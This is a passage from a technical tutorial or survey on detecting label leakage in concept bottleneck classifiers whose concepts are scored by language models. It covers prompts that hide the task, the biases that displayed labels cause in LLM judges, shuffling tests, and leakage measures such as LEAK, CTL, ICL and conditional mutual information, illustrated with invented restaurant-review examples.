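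For theoretical support, Narain and colleagues cite Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). That paper does use mutual information, but to measure how complete a set of concepts is:

$$\frac{I(Y;C)}{I(Y;C,X)}.$$

The score is 1 when the concepts contain everything the input reveals about the label. Better concepts leave less label information that could leak, so the ARDS argument has a sensible basis. But the score doesn't measure how much of the remaining information does leak, and Havasi and colleagues themselves explain that leakage improves label predictions.

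### The leakage scores and the 50-patient test

Narain and colleagues also report two leakage scores developed by Parisini and colleagues, one for extra information about the label and one for interconcept leakage. Averaged over the 14 tabular concepts, the first rises from 0.012 to 0.020 when the classifier is also given Llama 3's answers, and the second falls from 0.015 to 0.010. Narain and colleagues consider the rise immaterial and conclude that leakage is lower overall. All four scores are so close to zero that neither change is convincing.

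The scores cover only the tabular concepts and none of the eight from Llama 3, so the result doesn't show whether the discharge summaries leak the diagnosis. At most, it suggests that adding information from the notes didn't make the network's predictions of organ failure much leakier.

The larger classifier also did better on 50 unseen patients, 21 of whom had ARDS. Accuracy was 0.80 (40 correct predictions) with Llama 3's concepts and 0.68 (34 correct) without them. The larger classifier found 20 of the ARDS cases rather than 12, but raised nine false alarms rather than seven. Six more correct predictions out of 50 is an encouraging but imprecise result. The test is evidence that the method works on new patients, but it does not show why, because the classifier still had Llama 3's answers about the records and a diagnosis stated there would help it as much as before.

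Narain and colleagues acknowledge that Llama 3 may introduce leakage, and say that users can easily fix it by editing the concepts. In one example, Llama 3 wrongly detects ARDS in a patient's notes and the classifier gives a false positive. Changing the ARDS concept to "no" restores the correct prediction, but the person making that change has entered the diagnosis. Correcting Llama 3's concepts raised accuracy on the test set from 0.79 to 0.94, but they corrected concepts only for patients the classifier had got wrong, and identifying those patients requires knowing the label.

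## Testing with prompts that hide the task

A developer who suspects that a scorer is guessing the label can change what the prompt reveals about the task, score the same texts again and compare the answers. The main tool is the label-ablated prompt, a scoring prompt that removes the task, the label names and any other hint of the label. Some systems already use prompts that don't name the task, including the Text Bottleneck Model's scoring prompt and the pneumonia prompt in the ARDS classifier. For these, the developer would add the task instead.

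### Four versions of one prompt

Suppose a classifier predicts whether a restaurant review is favourable, and one of its concepts is "praises the service". Every version of the prompt ends with the same words:

> Read the review below. Does the writer praise the service, meaning the staff, their manner or the speed of the meal? Count only what the review states. Answer yes or no.

Only the opening changes:

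| Condition | Opening of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Task shown | We are predicting whether reviews are favourable or unfavourable, and your answer will help. |
| Task hidden | We are keeping a record of what reviews mention, and your answer will help. |
| False task | We are predicting whether reviewers are residents or visitors, and your answer will help. |
| Suggested label | We are keeping a record of what reviews mention, and your answer will help. Another reader classified this review as unfavourable. |

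The hidden version has its own opening so that every prompt includes a reason for the question. In the suggested-label condition, the scorer reads each review in two separate calls, once with "unfavourable" and once with "favourable". The earlier review about the lamb never mentions the service, so the correct answer is "no" for every prompt.

The false task controls for the effect of naming any task. A scorer might answer more carefully, or say "yes" more often, when told that its answers will be used to make predictions. If so, the false task should have much the same effect as the true one. If only the true task makes the answers follow the verdict, the cause is more likely the task's subject. A developer who knows where the reviewers live can also check whether naming the false task makes the answers depend on residence.

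However, a scorer may ignore the false task. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, found that small open models often ignore what a prompt tells them about categories. For three collections of political texts, they swapped the definitions of the labels, so that a name like "rally" came with the definition of another kind of protest. On American protest reports, Mistral-7B followed the swapped definitions in 11 percent of its answers and kept to the original meanings in 56 percent. Current large models may follow instructions better, but scores that stay the same under a false task are still only weak evidence against leakage.

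The model, its settings, the texts, the concept definition and the response options have to stay the same in all four conditions. Changing the response options alone can change an answer. When Camuffo and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether one business model was better than another, it nearly always answered "no", but its answers leaned towards "yes" when the options were a five-point scale or a probability.

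Deleting one sentence may not remove every hint of the label from a prompt. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) replaces the names of political events with placeholders such as LABEL_1, but the instruction and some definitions still mention the original names. As the paper acknowledges, its results therefore don't isolate the effect of the names' familiar meanings. In a concept bottleneck, a response guide might hint at the label by listing "gives the place five stars" as evidence of good service. The developer should remove such hints before using the same cleaned definition in every condition, so that the concept doesn't change along with the task.

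Leaving the task in the prompt and telling the scorer to ignore it is unreliable. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 rate a summary from 0 to 5, with or without a note giving a revision number and a low score from an earlier evaluation. The note lowered the average rating by 0.43 points. When the prompt also told the model to disregard such notes, the drop was 0.46. In a separate classification test, however, the same warning removed the average loss of accuracy.

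### What to measure

The developer measures each concept's leakage, $I(S;Y\mid C)$, using human concept values as $C$. The developer also measures concept accuracy and the accuracy of the whole bottleneck. Before measuring bottleneck accuracy, the developer has to refit the prediction layer to training texts scored with the same version of the prompt. Otherwise, if hiding the task makes "yes" rarer for every text, the old weights will fit badly and accuracy may fall for a reason unrelated to leakage.

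An invented example with a single concept shows why all three are necessary. Suppose 500 of 1,000 reviews are favourable, and human readers find that 300 of the favourable reviews and 100 of the unfavourable ones praise the service. A classifier using the human readers' answers would predict "favourable" whenever a review praises the service. It would be right for 300 favourable and 400 unfavourable reviews, or 70 percent of the total.

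The first column of figures gives the scorer's answers when the prompt names the task. The other three are possible results of hiding it.

| | Task shown | Hidden: cue removed | Hidden: no change | Hidden: context lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for favourable reviews that praise the service | 95% | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| "Yes" for unfavourable reviews that praise the service | 80% | 95% | 80% | 50% |
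| "Yes" for favourable reviews that don't | 50% | 10% | 50% | 45% |
| "Yes" for unfavourable reviews that don't | 5% | 5% | 5% | 22.5% |
| Leakage, $I(S;Y\mid C)$, in bits | 0.13 | 0.004 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Concept accuracy | 84.5% | 94.0% | 84.5% | 71.0% |
| Bottleneck accuracy, refitted | 78.5% | 69.0% | 78.5% | 69.0% |

To calculate the leakage, the developer treats reviews that praise the service separately from those that don't. When the prompt names the task, the scorer says "yes" for 120 of the 600 reviews that don't praise the service, or 20 percent. A third of these 600 reviews are favourable, so the label information in their scores is

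$$h(0.2)-\tfrac{1}{3}h(0.5)-\tfrac{2}{3}h(0.05)\approx 0.198 \text{ bits}.$$

The same calculation gives 0.033 bits for the 400 reviews that do praise the service. The weighted average is $0.6\times 0.198+0.4\times 0.033\approx 0.13$ bits.

In the "cue removed" column, hiding the task nearly eliminates the leakage and raises concept accuracy by 9.5 points. The bottleneck's accuracy falls by the same amount, to close to the 70 percent achievable with the human values. This drop is desirable because the extra accuracy came from the scorer's guess at the verdict.

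In the "context lost" column, bottleneck accuracy falls by the same amount, but this time because the scorer misreads the concept in 29 percent of reviews. Leakage also falls, but that is not a sign of improvement when concept accuracy falls with it, since a scorer that answers at random leaks nothing. A developer who looked only at bottleneck accuracy could not tell this result from the previous one.

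With many concepts, leakage can also fall without changing the bottleneck's accuracy, because other scores contain the same information about the verdict. The developer should therefore test each concept separately as well as all of them together. A concept's average score is a poor measure of leakage, since naming the task could raise its scores on favourable reviews and lower them on unfavourable ones, leaving the average unchanged.

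### When hiding the task changes nothing

In the "no change" column, the scorer's answers are exactly the same as before and still leak 0.13 bits. The scorer can infer the verdict from remarks such as "We will be back", even when the prompt doesn't name the task. Hiding the task removes one cue, so the change in leakage measures that cue's effect. The remaining leakage may come from the text.

The developer can detect the remaining leakage only by using the human concept values. Without them, the developer would see two identical sets of scores and might wrongly conclude that the scorer was sound. As before, mistakes in the human values can make a sound scorer look leaky. But these mistakes affect the results for both prompts, so they probably distort the comparison between prompts less than they distort the leakage measured for each prompt, though they may not cancel out exactly.

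The suggested label avoids part of this problem because it changes the scorer's information about the verdict without changing the text. Suppose the scorer returns "yes" for 25 percent of the reviews that don't praise the service when the suggested label is "favourable", and for 10 percent when it is "unfavourable". The reviews are identical, so the suggestion must have caused the 15-point difference, apart from random variation between calls. The developer can establish this without human-assigned values, which are needed only to tell which answers are right.

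That result would show that a belief about the verdict can change the answers about service. It would not measure leakage in ordinary use, where nobody supplies a verdict. Another reader's stated opinion might affect the scorer's answers more than its own guess does, or it might have little effect if it plainly contradicts the review.

### When the scorer needs the context

Naming the task in the prompt can clarify what a concept means. In hospital notes, "discharge" can mean leaving the hospital or fluid from a wound. If the prompt names infection prediction as the task, it is clear that the concept "mentions discharge" refers to fluid. Hiding the task may therefore lower concept accuracy even without label leakage. One remedy is to add the missing context to the definition ("fluid from a wound") and repeat the test with the same definition in every condition.

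Changing the context in a prompt can change what the question means. Camuffo and colleagues gave a language model two descriptions of a business and asked which was more likely to succeed, from the viewpoint of an investor, the founder or an environmental activist. Changing the role from founder to activist moved the answers by 85 percentage points. An activist may reasonably have a different idea of success, although the paper treats the change as unwanted variation. If renaming the task changes the scores a lot, the new name may similarly have changed which meaning of the concept the model applies.

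Naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk as a backer of one of the businesses, rather than an unknown investor, moved the answers by about 13 points. This effect is smaller but harder to excuse. A famous investor might still be relevant to a business's likelihood of success, but would be irrelevant to a question about what a text contains. The experiment used a single pair of descriptions, so neither figure is strong evidence about other texts.

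### Evidence from displayed labels

A brief search found no experiment, with 2026 models or older ones, that compares a concept bottleneck's scores when the scoring prompt reveals the task with its scores when the prompt hides it. The closest evidence comes from studies in which a language model judges the same content under different labels.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, varied the author shown to the judge. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models wrote no new text, so they could not recognise their own style. They then rated the sets from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities. The prompt described each set as either the judge's own selection or another language model's, and half of these descriptions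 were false.

Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own selections with others that the judge had rated about equally without labels. Judges rated a set 0.43 points higher on average when the prompt attributed it to them. The set's true author had no significant effect on the rating.

They repeated the test with 90 research proposals, which are closer to the texts that a classifier might score. The ten models wrote the proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them all in a similar style. On scales from 1 to 10, attributing a proposal to the judge had these effects:

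| Scale | Change in rating | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | +0.196 | below 0.001 |
| Novelty | +0.244 | 0.003 |
| Excitement | +0.206 | below 0.001 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.047 | 0.202 |
| Feasibility | −0.116 | 0.016 |

The reversal on feasibility matters most for concept scores. With the label, the judge rated the same text slightly more novel and slightly less feasible, whereas a better general impression alone should have raised every rating. Perhaps the models associate their own ideas with boldness, although the experiment doesn't test this. The evidence for the reversal is weaker than for the overall effect, since a p-value of 0.016 would not pass a strict correction for testing five scales.

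The study shows that a displayed label can change ratings of separate qualities, in different directions, in models from 2026. But all these labels concern authorship, while a concept scorer's guess concerns the task, so the study does not estimate how much a star rating would change an answer about service. The changes in the proposal ratings are also small, at most a quarter of a point.

Kapetanovic and colleagues come closer to the suggested-label condition because they showed the model a label from the classification itself. GPT-4.1 sorted commercial messages into three categories by how well they complied with a campaign's rules. For 219 messages that an earlier classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers picked one of the two wrong categories at random and presented it to GPT-4.1 as the earlier result. Accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. Of the 167 messages that GPT-4.1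 had classified correctly without the suggested label, 17 (10 percent) switched to the suggested category.

Kapetanovic and colleagues caution that their note not only changed the label but also described the message as a revision. The suggested label also answered the same question GPT-4.1 had to answer, so the model could copy it. In a concept bottleneck, the suggested label would be "unfavourable" and the question would be about the service. The label would then affect the answer only indirectly, so the effect is probably weaker, though no result here confirms that.

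Political scientists have found such indirect effects in text annotation. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), language models labelled political statements with or without the name of an Austrian party. They rated statements more positively when the prompt attributed them to the Greens or the centre-left party, and more negatively when it named the centre-right or far-right party. Human coders in an earlier study had reacted only to the Greens and the far right. Some of the shift in the models' labels may be reasonable, because a party's name can help to interpret an ambiguous statement.

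A displayed label can also affect a comparison of equally good texts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) takes two summaries from the same language model and labels one as written by a language model and the other as written by traditional software. Across five open models, the labels moved 29 to 51 percent of the probability towards the verdict they favoured.

### Averages, texts and repeated calls

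An average effect near zero can hide larger effects on individual texts. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename. Gemini's average rating was 0.05 points lower when the filename contained "Chen" than when it contained "Sergey". But "Chen" raised the rating by 0.24 for an answer to an exam question and lowered the rating by 0.35 for a passage from a popular book.

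Popov then repeated the experiment with 90 texts written by language models. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, about 18 percent of the variation due to filenames was consistent across texts, compared with about 63 percent for each of the other two models. A developer who hides the task should therefore check how the answers change for each text, not just on average.

Running the same prompt twice is also necessary, because a scorer's answer can vary between runs. But repeated runs don't show how the scorer handles different texts. Kapetanovic and colleagues attempted 192,000 calls in their main experiment but used only 20 texts, so their results provide little evidence about other texts. With a fixed budget, making a few calls for each of several hundred reviews is more informative than making thousands for each of a handful.

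The test should also give the model the text in the same way the working classifier does. When Popov included the exam answer in the prompt, naming Claude in the filename raised Sonnet 5.5's average rating from 3.56 to 4.25. When Sonnet opened the answer as an uploaded file, the same filename lowered the rating from 4.77 to 4.49. The two sets of runs also used different software, so the cause of the difference is uncertain, but a result from one setup may not hold in another.

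### Hiding the outcome when proposing concepts

A developer can also hide the outcome from the model that proposes the concepts. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng and colleagues search for concepts that predict outcomes such as hospital readmission. If the language model's existing knowledge of the outcome might be misleading, they suggest asking it for a concept that predicts "some label Y". The model then has to rely more on the concepts already in use and on any data in the prompt.

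Prompts that hide the task are meant to keep mistaken beliefs out of the choice of concepts, but they might also reduce label restatement. A model that doesn't know that Y means "favourable" is less likely to propose "overall satisfaction" as a concept. Hiding the task would help less if the prompt also contained labelled reviews, since a few of these would make the meaning of Y obvious.

Hiding the outcome in the prompt that proposes concepts doesn't hide it in the separate prompt that scores them. Barlier and Skrlj instead show the concept-proposing model which crowdfunding projects succeeded and omit the outcome from the scoring prompt. The outcome can still leak into the scoring prompt through a concept's description, for instance if the first model defines a concept as "wording typical of successful campaigns".

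## Testing with concept-only baselines and leakage measures

Withholding the task from the prompt shows how much that one cue affects the scores. To estimate how much label information the scores carry in ordinary use, a developer can leave the prompt unchanged and compare the bottleneck with other classifiers. The most useful comparison is with a concept-only baseline, which here means a classifier given concept values that the scorer's guess at the label could not have affected. In practice, these are values assigned by people. The term could also describe any concept bottleneck, or a mixed system without its tabular data.

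### Human values in the same prediction layer

The baseline uses the same concepts, training texts and type of prediction layer as the bottleneck, but its concept values come from people instead of the language model. If the bottleneck predicts the label better, its scores contain label information that the human annotations lack. In the weather example, the bottleneck would be right 85 percent of the time and the baseline 50 percent. If the bottleneck does no better than the baseline, its scores may still leak, because errors from misreading the texts can offset the accuracy gained from leakage.

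A developer can also keep the weights that the prediction layer learned from the scorer's answers and enter human values in place of the scores. Parisini and colleagues measure the damage as

$$S_{\text{int}} = A_{\text{refit}} - A_{\text{swap}},$$

where $A_{\text{refit}}$ is the accuracy of a layer trained on the true concept values and $A_{\text{swap}}$ is the accuracy after the swap. One of their comparisons shows how much ordinary accuracy figures can miss. They trained two networks on artificial pictures of solid shapes, and both reached 100 percent on the concepts and on the label. After the swap, one network stayed at 100 percent and the other fell to about 33 percent. Its scores were all on the correct side of 0.5, but its prediction layer had come to rely on their exact values.

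A poor result after the swap doesn't always indicate leakage when the scorer is a language model, although Parisini and colleagues hold that it does. They also hold that a good result doesn't rule leakage out. A scorer might mark a review as praising the service only when the praise is lavish. The prediction layer would then give a "yes" a large weight, which would be too large for labels from human readers who also count a brief compliment. Accuracy would fall after the swap even if the scorer had not used the verdict.

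### The scorer's own prediction

The scorer can also predict the label directly, in a separate call. Comparing the overall accuracy of these predictions with the bottleneck's is useful mainly when the bottleneck clearly does better, as on the home-equity task.

Texts on which the direct prediction is wrong are more informative. Suppose the scorer predicts the wrong verdict for 100 reviews. The concept-only baseline makes the same mistake on 35 of them, perhaps because those reviews praise the food and service but end badly. If the bottleneck makes the same mistake on 70, its scores seem to reflect the scorer's wrong guesses. The corresponding measure is $I(S;G\mid C)$, the information that the score $S$ carries about the guess $G$ beyond the human concept value $C$.

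This comparison helps to separate leakage from better reading. When a scorer guesses the label wrong, its concept scores should agree with the true label if it read the concept more carefully than the annotators, and with the guess if the guess leaked into the scores. But misreading a concept can also cause a wrong guess. If the scorer takes sarcastic praise of a waiter literally, it may get both the service score and the label wrong. The service score will then agree with the guess, even though the misreading caused the guess.

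### One concept against the full list

Comparing the best single concept with the full bottleneck shows whether the other concepts matter. When one concept provides nearly all the predictive power, as in the sports classifier that Wang and colleagues examined, it may restate the label, its score may leak, or it may simply be a very good predictor. Replacing the model's scores for that concept with human annotations helps to distinguish these cases, because a restated label will still predict well but the advantage of a leaky score will disappear.

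Many small leaks can make accuracy rise slowly but steadily as the list of concepts grows. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) therefore compares bottlenecks at the same number of effective concepts, meaning the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight per class. The paper tests image classifiers against a bottleneck with random weights, whose "concepts" have no meaning. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the random bottleneck was right 18 percent of the time with five effective concepts per class and 40 percent on average over settings from 5 to 30.

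Limiting the number of concepts doesn't always expose meaningless ones. On photographs of 200 bird species, the random bottleneck reached 69 percent accuracy with five concepts per class, while a label-free bottleneck (one trained without human concept labels) reached 54 percent with meaningful concepts. The underlying image network had already learned to recognise those species, so even random combinations of its outputs contained a good deal of information about them.

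### Irrelevant concepts

A developer can also have the scorer answer questions that have nothing to do with the label. For restaurant reviews, one question might be whether the text names a day of the week, which a simple word search can also answer. If a classifier predicts the label better from the scorer's answers to twenty such questions than from the search results, the scorer's answers leak information about the label.

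The concepts need to vary across reviews, because if almost no review mentions a concept, a scorer can pass by answering "no" every time. Nonsense words create a different problem. A question about them has no right answer, so the scorer has little to go on except its general impression, and any leak found this way would probably overstate leakage on clear concepts. The search results matter too, since a concept that seems irrelevant may be informative. For example, people who dine on Sundays might be happier with their meals.

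Image models have reached high accuracy even with irrelevant concepts. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters or with terms from Roman law. The classifiers still identified more than 85 percent of photographs from 100 categories.

The reason is partly algebraic. In these models, an image network turns a picture into a list of numbers $z$, a matrix $W_c$ turns $z$ into concept scores, and another matrix $W_F$ turns the scores into predictions. The result, $W_F W_c z$, equals $Wz$ for a single matrix $W$, so the concepts in the middle need not constrain the prediction. Srivastava and colleagues prove how far this goes. If $z$ has $d$ numbers, and $k$ concepts are random weighted sums of them, then a linear layer on the concepts can imitate any linear function $w^\top z + b$ with an expected squared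 error of at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{for } k<d,$$

and with no error once $k\ge d$. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of $z$ in any direction. In effect, $d$ different sums are enough to work out the $d$ original numbers.

Tapli and colleagues added a nonlinear step before the concept scores so that the matrices no longer merge. Replacing sensible concepts with random words then lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 25 points, from 85 percent to roughly 60 percent. Guessing would give 1 percent. The added step made the choice of concepts matter, but a lot of label information still got through.

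The algebra applies to text if a developer scores concepts by comparing embeddings and passes the scores straight to a linear layer, because each score is then a weighted sum of the numbers in the text's embedding. It doesn't apply when a language model answers each question in words. Those answers could still leak the label through irrelevant concepts, but measuring how much would require a test on text.

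### Shuffled scores

Shuffling moves one concept's scores from text to text. Depending on which texts exchange scores, it preserves different relationships:

| Texts that exchange scores | What the shuffle preserves | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| All texts | How often each score occurs | What a measure shows by chance |
| Texts with the same label | The link between score and label | Whether the score reflects the text beyond its label |
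| Texts with the same human concept values | The link between score and human values | Whether the score carries further label information |

Suppose the scorer agrees with human readers about the service in 80 percent of reviews. A developer then shuffles the scores among reviews with the same label, and agreement falls only to 77 percent. Nearly all the agreement could therefore have come from knowing the verdict, and only three percentage points depend on which favourable or unfavourable review the scorer was reading. Without this check, the developer might have taken 80 percent as a good result.

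The most direct test for leakage is to shuffle the scores among texts with the same human values. This breaks any remaining link between score and label, so repeating it a thousand times shows how large a leakage measure can get by chance. If the real scores give a larger value than almost every shuffle, chance is an unlikely explanation. The developer should match texts on the same human values that the leakage measure uses, either for one concept or for the whole list.

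### LEAK

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* introduces a measure called LEAK. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true positives that the classifier finds) and has a maximum of 1. The calculation has four steps:

1. Rank the concepts by how strongly their human values correlate with the label, weakest first.
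2. Train a linear classifier on the human values of the weakest concept alone, then of the two weakest, and so on up to all $k$. Call the F1 scores on test data $F^C_1,\dots,F^C_k$.
3. Do the same with the scorer's values to get $F^S_1,\dots,F^S_k$.
4. Add up the gaps in the scorer's favour, count the others as zero, and divide by the total room for improvement over the human values.

$$\text{LEAK}=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(F^S_\ell-F^C_\ell,\,0)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}(1-F^C_\ell)}$$

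The ranking should ignore the sign of the correlation. Otherwise "complains about the service", a strong predictor of bad reviews, would come first.

The table gives an invented example with three concepts from restaurant reviews.

| Concepts in the classifier | F1, human values | F1, scorer's values | Gap | Room above human values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions parking | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
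| + praises the service | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| + praises the food | 0.85 | 0.83 | −0.02, counted as 0 | 0.15 |

The positive gaps add up to 0.23 and the room for improvement adds up to 0.95, so LEAK is $0.23/0.95\approx 0.24$. Comparing the full classifiers would not have shown the leak, since the one using human values does slightly better with all three concepts. The leak shows up in the weakest concept, parking, because remarks about parking shouldn't predict the verdict nearly as well as the model's parking scores do.

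The ranking also makes LEAK weigh concepts unequally. A leaky score for parking can affect all three steps, but a leaky score for food can affect only the last. This weighting makes sense if the concern is that irrelevant concepts seem important, but it means that LEAK doesn't measure an amount of information.

### Concepts-task and interconcept leakage

Parisini and colleagues' two scores do measure information. Let $S_i$ and $C_i$ be the scorer's value and the true value of concept $i$, and let $H$ stand for uncertainty. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of a concept is

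$$\text{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(S_i;Y)-I(C_i;Y)}{H(Y)}\right),$$

and the interconcept leakage score (ICL) of a pair is

$$\text{ICL}_{ij}=\max\bigl(0,\ R(S_i,S_j)-R(C_i,C_j)\bigr),\qquad R(A,B)=\frac{I(A;B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}}.$$

Here $R$ is the information that two values share, scaled so that it can't exceed 1. A bottleneck's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs of concepts. ICL is relevant to halos because a scorer that lets one impression affect several answers makes those answers more alike than the true values are.

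In an earlier example, food and service each matched a review's verdict 80 percent of the time, and the scorer copied a correct verdict into half of its service answers. The service score therefore matches the verdict 90 percent of the time, and its CTL is $h(0.8)-h(0.9)\approx 0.25$. The food score is sound and has a CTL of 0, so the average of the two is 0.13. The two true concepts agree in 68 percent of reviews and the two scores agree in 74 percent, so the ICL is $h(0.68)-h(0.74)\approx 0.08$.

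Parisini and colleagues call one model leakier than another if one of its two leakage scores is clearly higher and the other is not clearly lower. If one score rises and the other falls, the rule does not determine which model is leakier. This happened with the ARDS classifier, but its developers still concluded that leakage had gone down.

To check the CTL and ICL leakage scores, Parisini and colleagues trained image and tabular models on six artificial datasets and compared the scores with the damage $S_{\text{int}}$ from swapping in true concept values. The correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.48 to 0.86 for ICL, which is fair support for using these measures on trained networks with soft concept scores. For a language model's hard concept scores, a developer can calculate the same quantities by counting.

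### Conditional mutual information

CTL and LEAK both subtract the performance of the true values from that of the scores, so misreading can cancel leakage. The conditional measure avoids this by giving a classifier both sets of values:

$$I(S;Y\mid C)=H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid S,C).$$

Ragkousis and Parbhoo estimate it with decision trees. One tree sorts the cases by their yes/no concept values until those values can separate them no further, and the method then checks whether a soft score can split any of the remaining groups. Suppose 100 reviews look the same in the human values, and half of them are favourable. A cut-off on the soft service score divides them into 60 reviews, of which 42 are favourable, and 40 reviews, of which 8 are. The leakage in that group is

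$$1-\bigl(0.6\,h(0.7)+0.4\,h(0.2)\bigr)\approx 0.18\text{ bits}.$$

The tree also shows which reviews the leak affects. Ragkousis and Parbhoo treat hard scores as leak-free, but a language model's hard scores can leak too, so the first tree should use concept values assigned by people instead.

Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier $q_C$ on the human values and another, $q_{SC}$, on the human values and the scores together. The estimate is the average advantage of the better-informed classifier on $N$ held-out texts:

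$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{q_{SC}(y_n\mid s_n,c_n)}{q_C(y_n\mid c_n)}.$$

If the correct label gets a probability of 0.60 from the human values and 0.75 from both, that text contributes $\log_2 1.25\approx 0.32$ bits. The probabilities must be realistic, so Makonnen and colleagues first adjust overconfident classifiers. In their simulations, the estimate generally fell when they reduced the leakage, as it should. It was sometimes negative in their smallest datasets. True mutual information can't be negative, so this is a sign of estimation error. XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, gave the steadiest results.

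The measures can disagree sharply. The next table applies them to invented scorers from earlier in the text, taking F1 as equal to accuracy.

| Scorer | LEAK | CTL | ICL | $I(S;Y\mid C)$ for one affected concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 concepts like the weather, label copied into a fifth of the answers | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.11 bits |
| Food and service, verdict copied into half of the service answers | 0.25 or 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.27 bits |
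| "Praises the food", often misread and sometimes copied | 0 | 0 | – | 0.02 bits |

In the weather case, CTL and ICL are close to zero because they measure only single concepts and pairs. LEAK is large because it combines 25 weak signals, as a prediction layer would. For food and service, LEAK depends on which of two equally relevant concepts is ranked first. In the last row, only the conditional measure detects the leak, because misreading hides it from the others. A developer with enough human-labelled texts should rely mainly on the conditional measure, for single concepts and for the whole list, and use LEAK to check whether the predictions come from irrelevant concepts.

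### Results for vision-language bottlenecks

The largest set of LEAK results comes from image classifiers supervised by vision-language models, which match pictures with descriptions or answer questions about them. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares five methods on three datasets. The classifier detects a red pill-shaped object in artificial scenes with 42 concepts in Shapes3d, predicts whether a celebrity is male or female from 39 concepts such as eyeglasses in CelebA, and identifies one of 200 bird species from 112 concepts in CUB. Every method used the same human-defined concept list, so poor concept choice can't explain the differences between them.

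| Source of the concept values | Shapes3d: label F1 | LEAK | CelebA: label F1 | LEAK | CUB: label F1 | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotations | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| LLaVa, answering yes/no questions | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| CLIP similarity, used directly | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| CLIP similarity, learned by a network (label-free bottleneck) | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
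| Object detector (VLG-CBM) | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Label accuracy and concept quality were not strongly correlated. On CelebA, all five methods predicted the label about equally well, while LEAK ranged from 0.41 to 0.99. On Shapes3d, the label-free bottleneck nearly matched the network trained on human annotations, although its concept accuracy score was 0.31 against 0.99. (Many of the concept scores are below 0.5, the value for guessing on the usual AUROC scale, so their order is more trustworthy than their size.)

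In the Shapes3d task, 28 of the 42 concepts describe the floor, the wall or the object's size, none of which affects whether the object is a red pill. These concepts come first in the ranking and account for two thirds of the steps. The LEAK values of 0.64 and 0.81 are too high to come from the remaining third alone, so some of the leakage must have been in the scores for irrelevant concepts such as floor colour, which helped to identify the pill.

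The prompt probably caused the LLaVa result on CelebA. It gave each training image's class, male or female, before asking whether the image contained a concept. LLaVa therefore had the person's class when it answered questions about goatees and lipstick, and those two concepts became the most entangled with others. The network trained on these answers had a LEAK of 0.99. The experiment didn't include a prompt without the class name, so it doesn't prove that the name caused the leak, but a developer should certainly remove it.

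The same prompt named the bird species in CUB, where LEAK was only 0.02, but this low value doesn't show that the prompt did no harm. The usual version of CUB gives every bird its species' majority attributes, so the human values alone nearly identify the species. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, which uses that version, correcting just five concepts raised one classifier's accuracy to 96.9 percent. Scores can hardly predict the label better than such values do, so LEAK will be near zero whatever the prompt contains.

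### The shuffled-concept tests of November 2026

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for leakage by shuffling the concept values across all training images and then retraining the classifier. A network trained on shuffled values can't learn what the concepts mean, so its predictions should be no better than guesses. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, two bottlenecks with hard scores were right 1 percent of the time, the rate expected from chance. A label-free bottleneck with soft scores was right 65.3 percent of the time, compared with 64.8 percent when trained on the unshuffled values, so the meaning of its 892 concepts did not improve its accuracy.

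The paper's other test replaces all the scores with reference values. Accuracy rose from 62.0 to 75.1 percent for an ordinary hard bottleneck but fell sharply for the label-free bottleneck. This result is harder to interpret because the reference values came from CLIP rather than people, and because the label-free bottleneck had no yes/no scores to replace. The test instead replaced each of its scores with the average for images with the same reference value, and that loss of detail could have lowered accuracy by itself.

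Shuffling training values makes sense only for a scorer that learns from them. A language model that answers questions from a prompt has no such values, so the clean result for hard bottlenecks doesn't carry over to it. The test would suit the classifier that Sun and colleagues built from RoBERTa. If a developer shuffled the embedding scores and then applied Automatic Concept Correction, the targets would still reveal the label, and the developer could detect this from a classifier that beat chance. The leakage measures work unchanged on text because they need only labels, scores and reference values. A developer can't predict from the image results how large those measures will be for a language model.

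### When human values mislead

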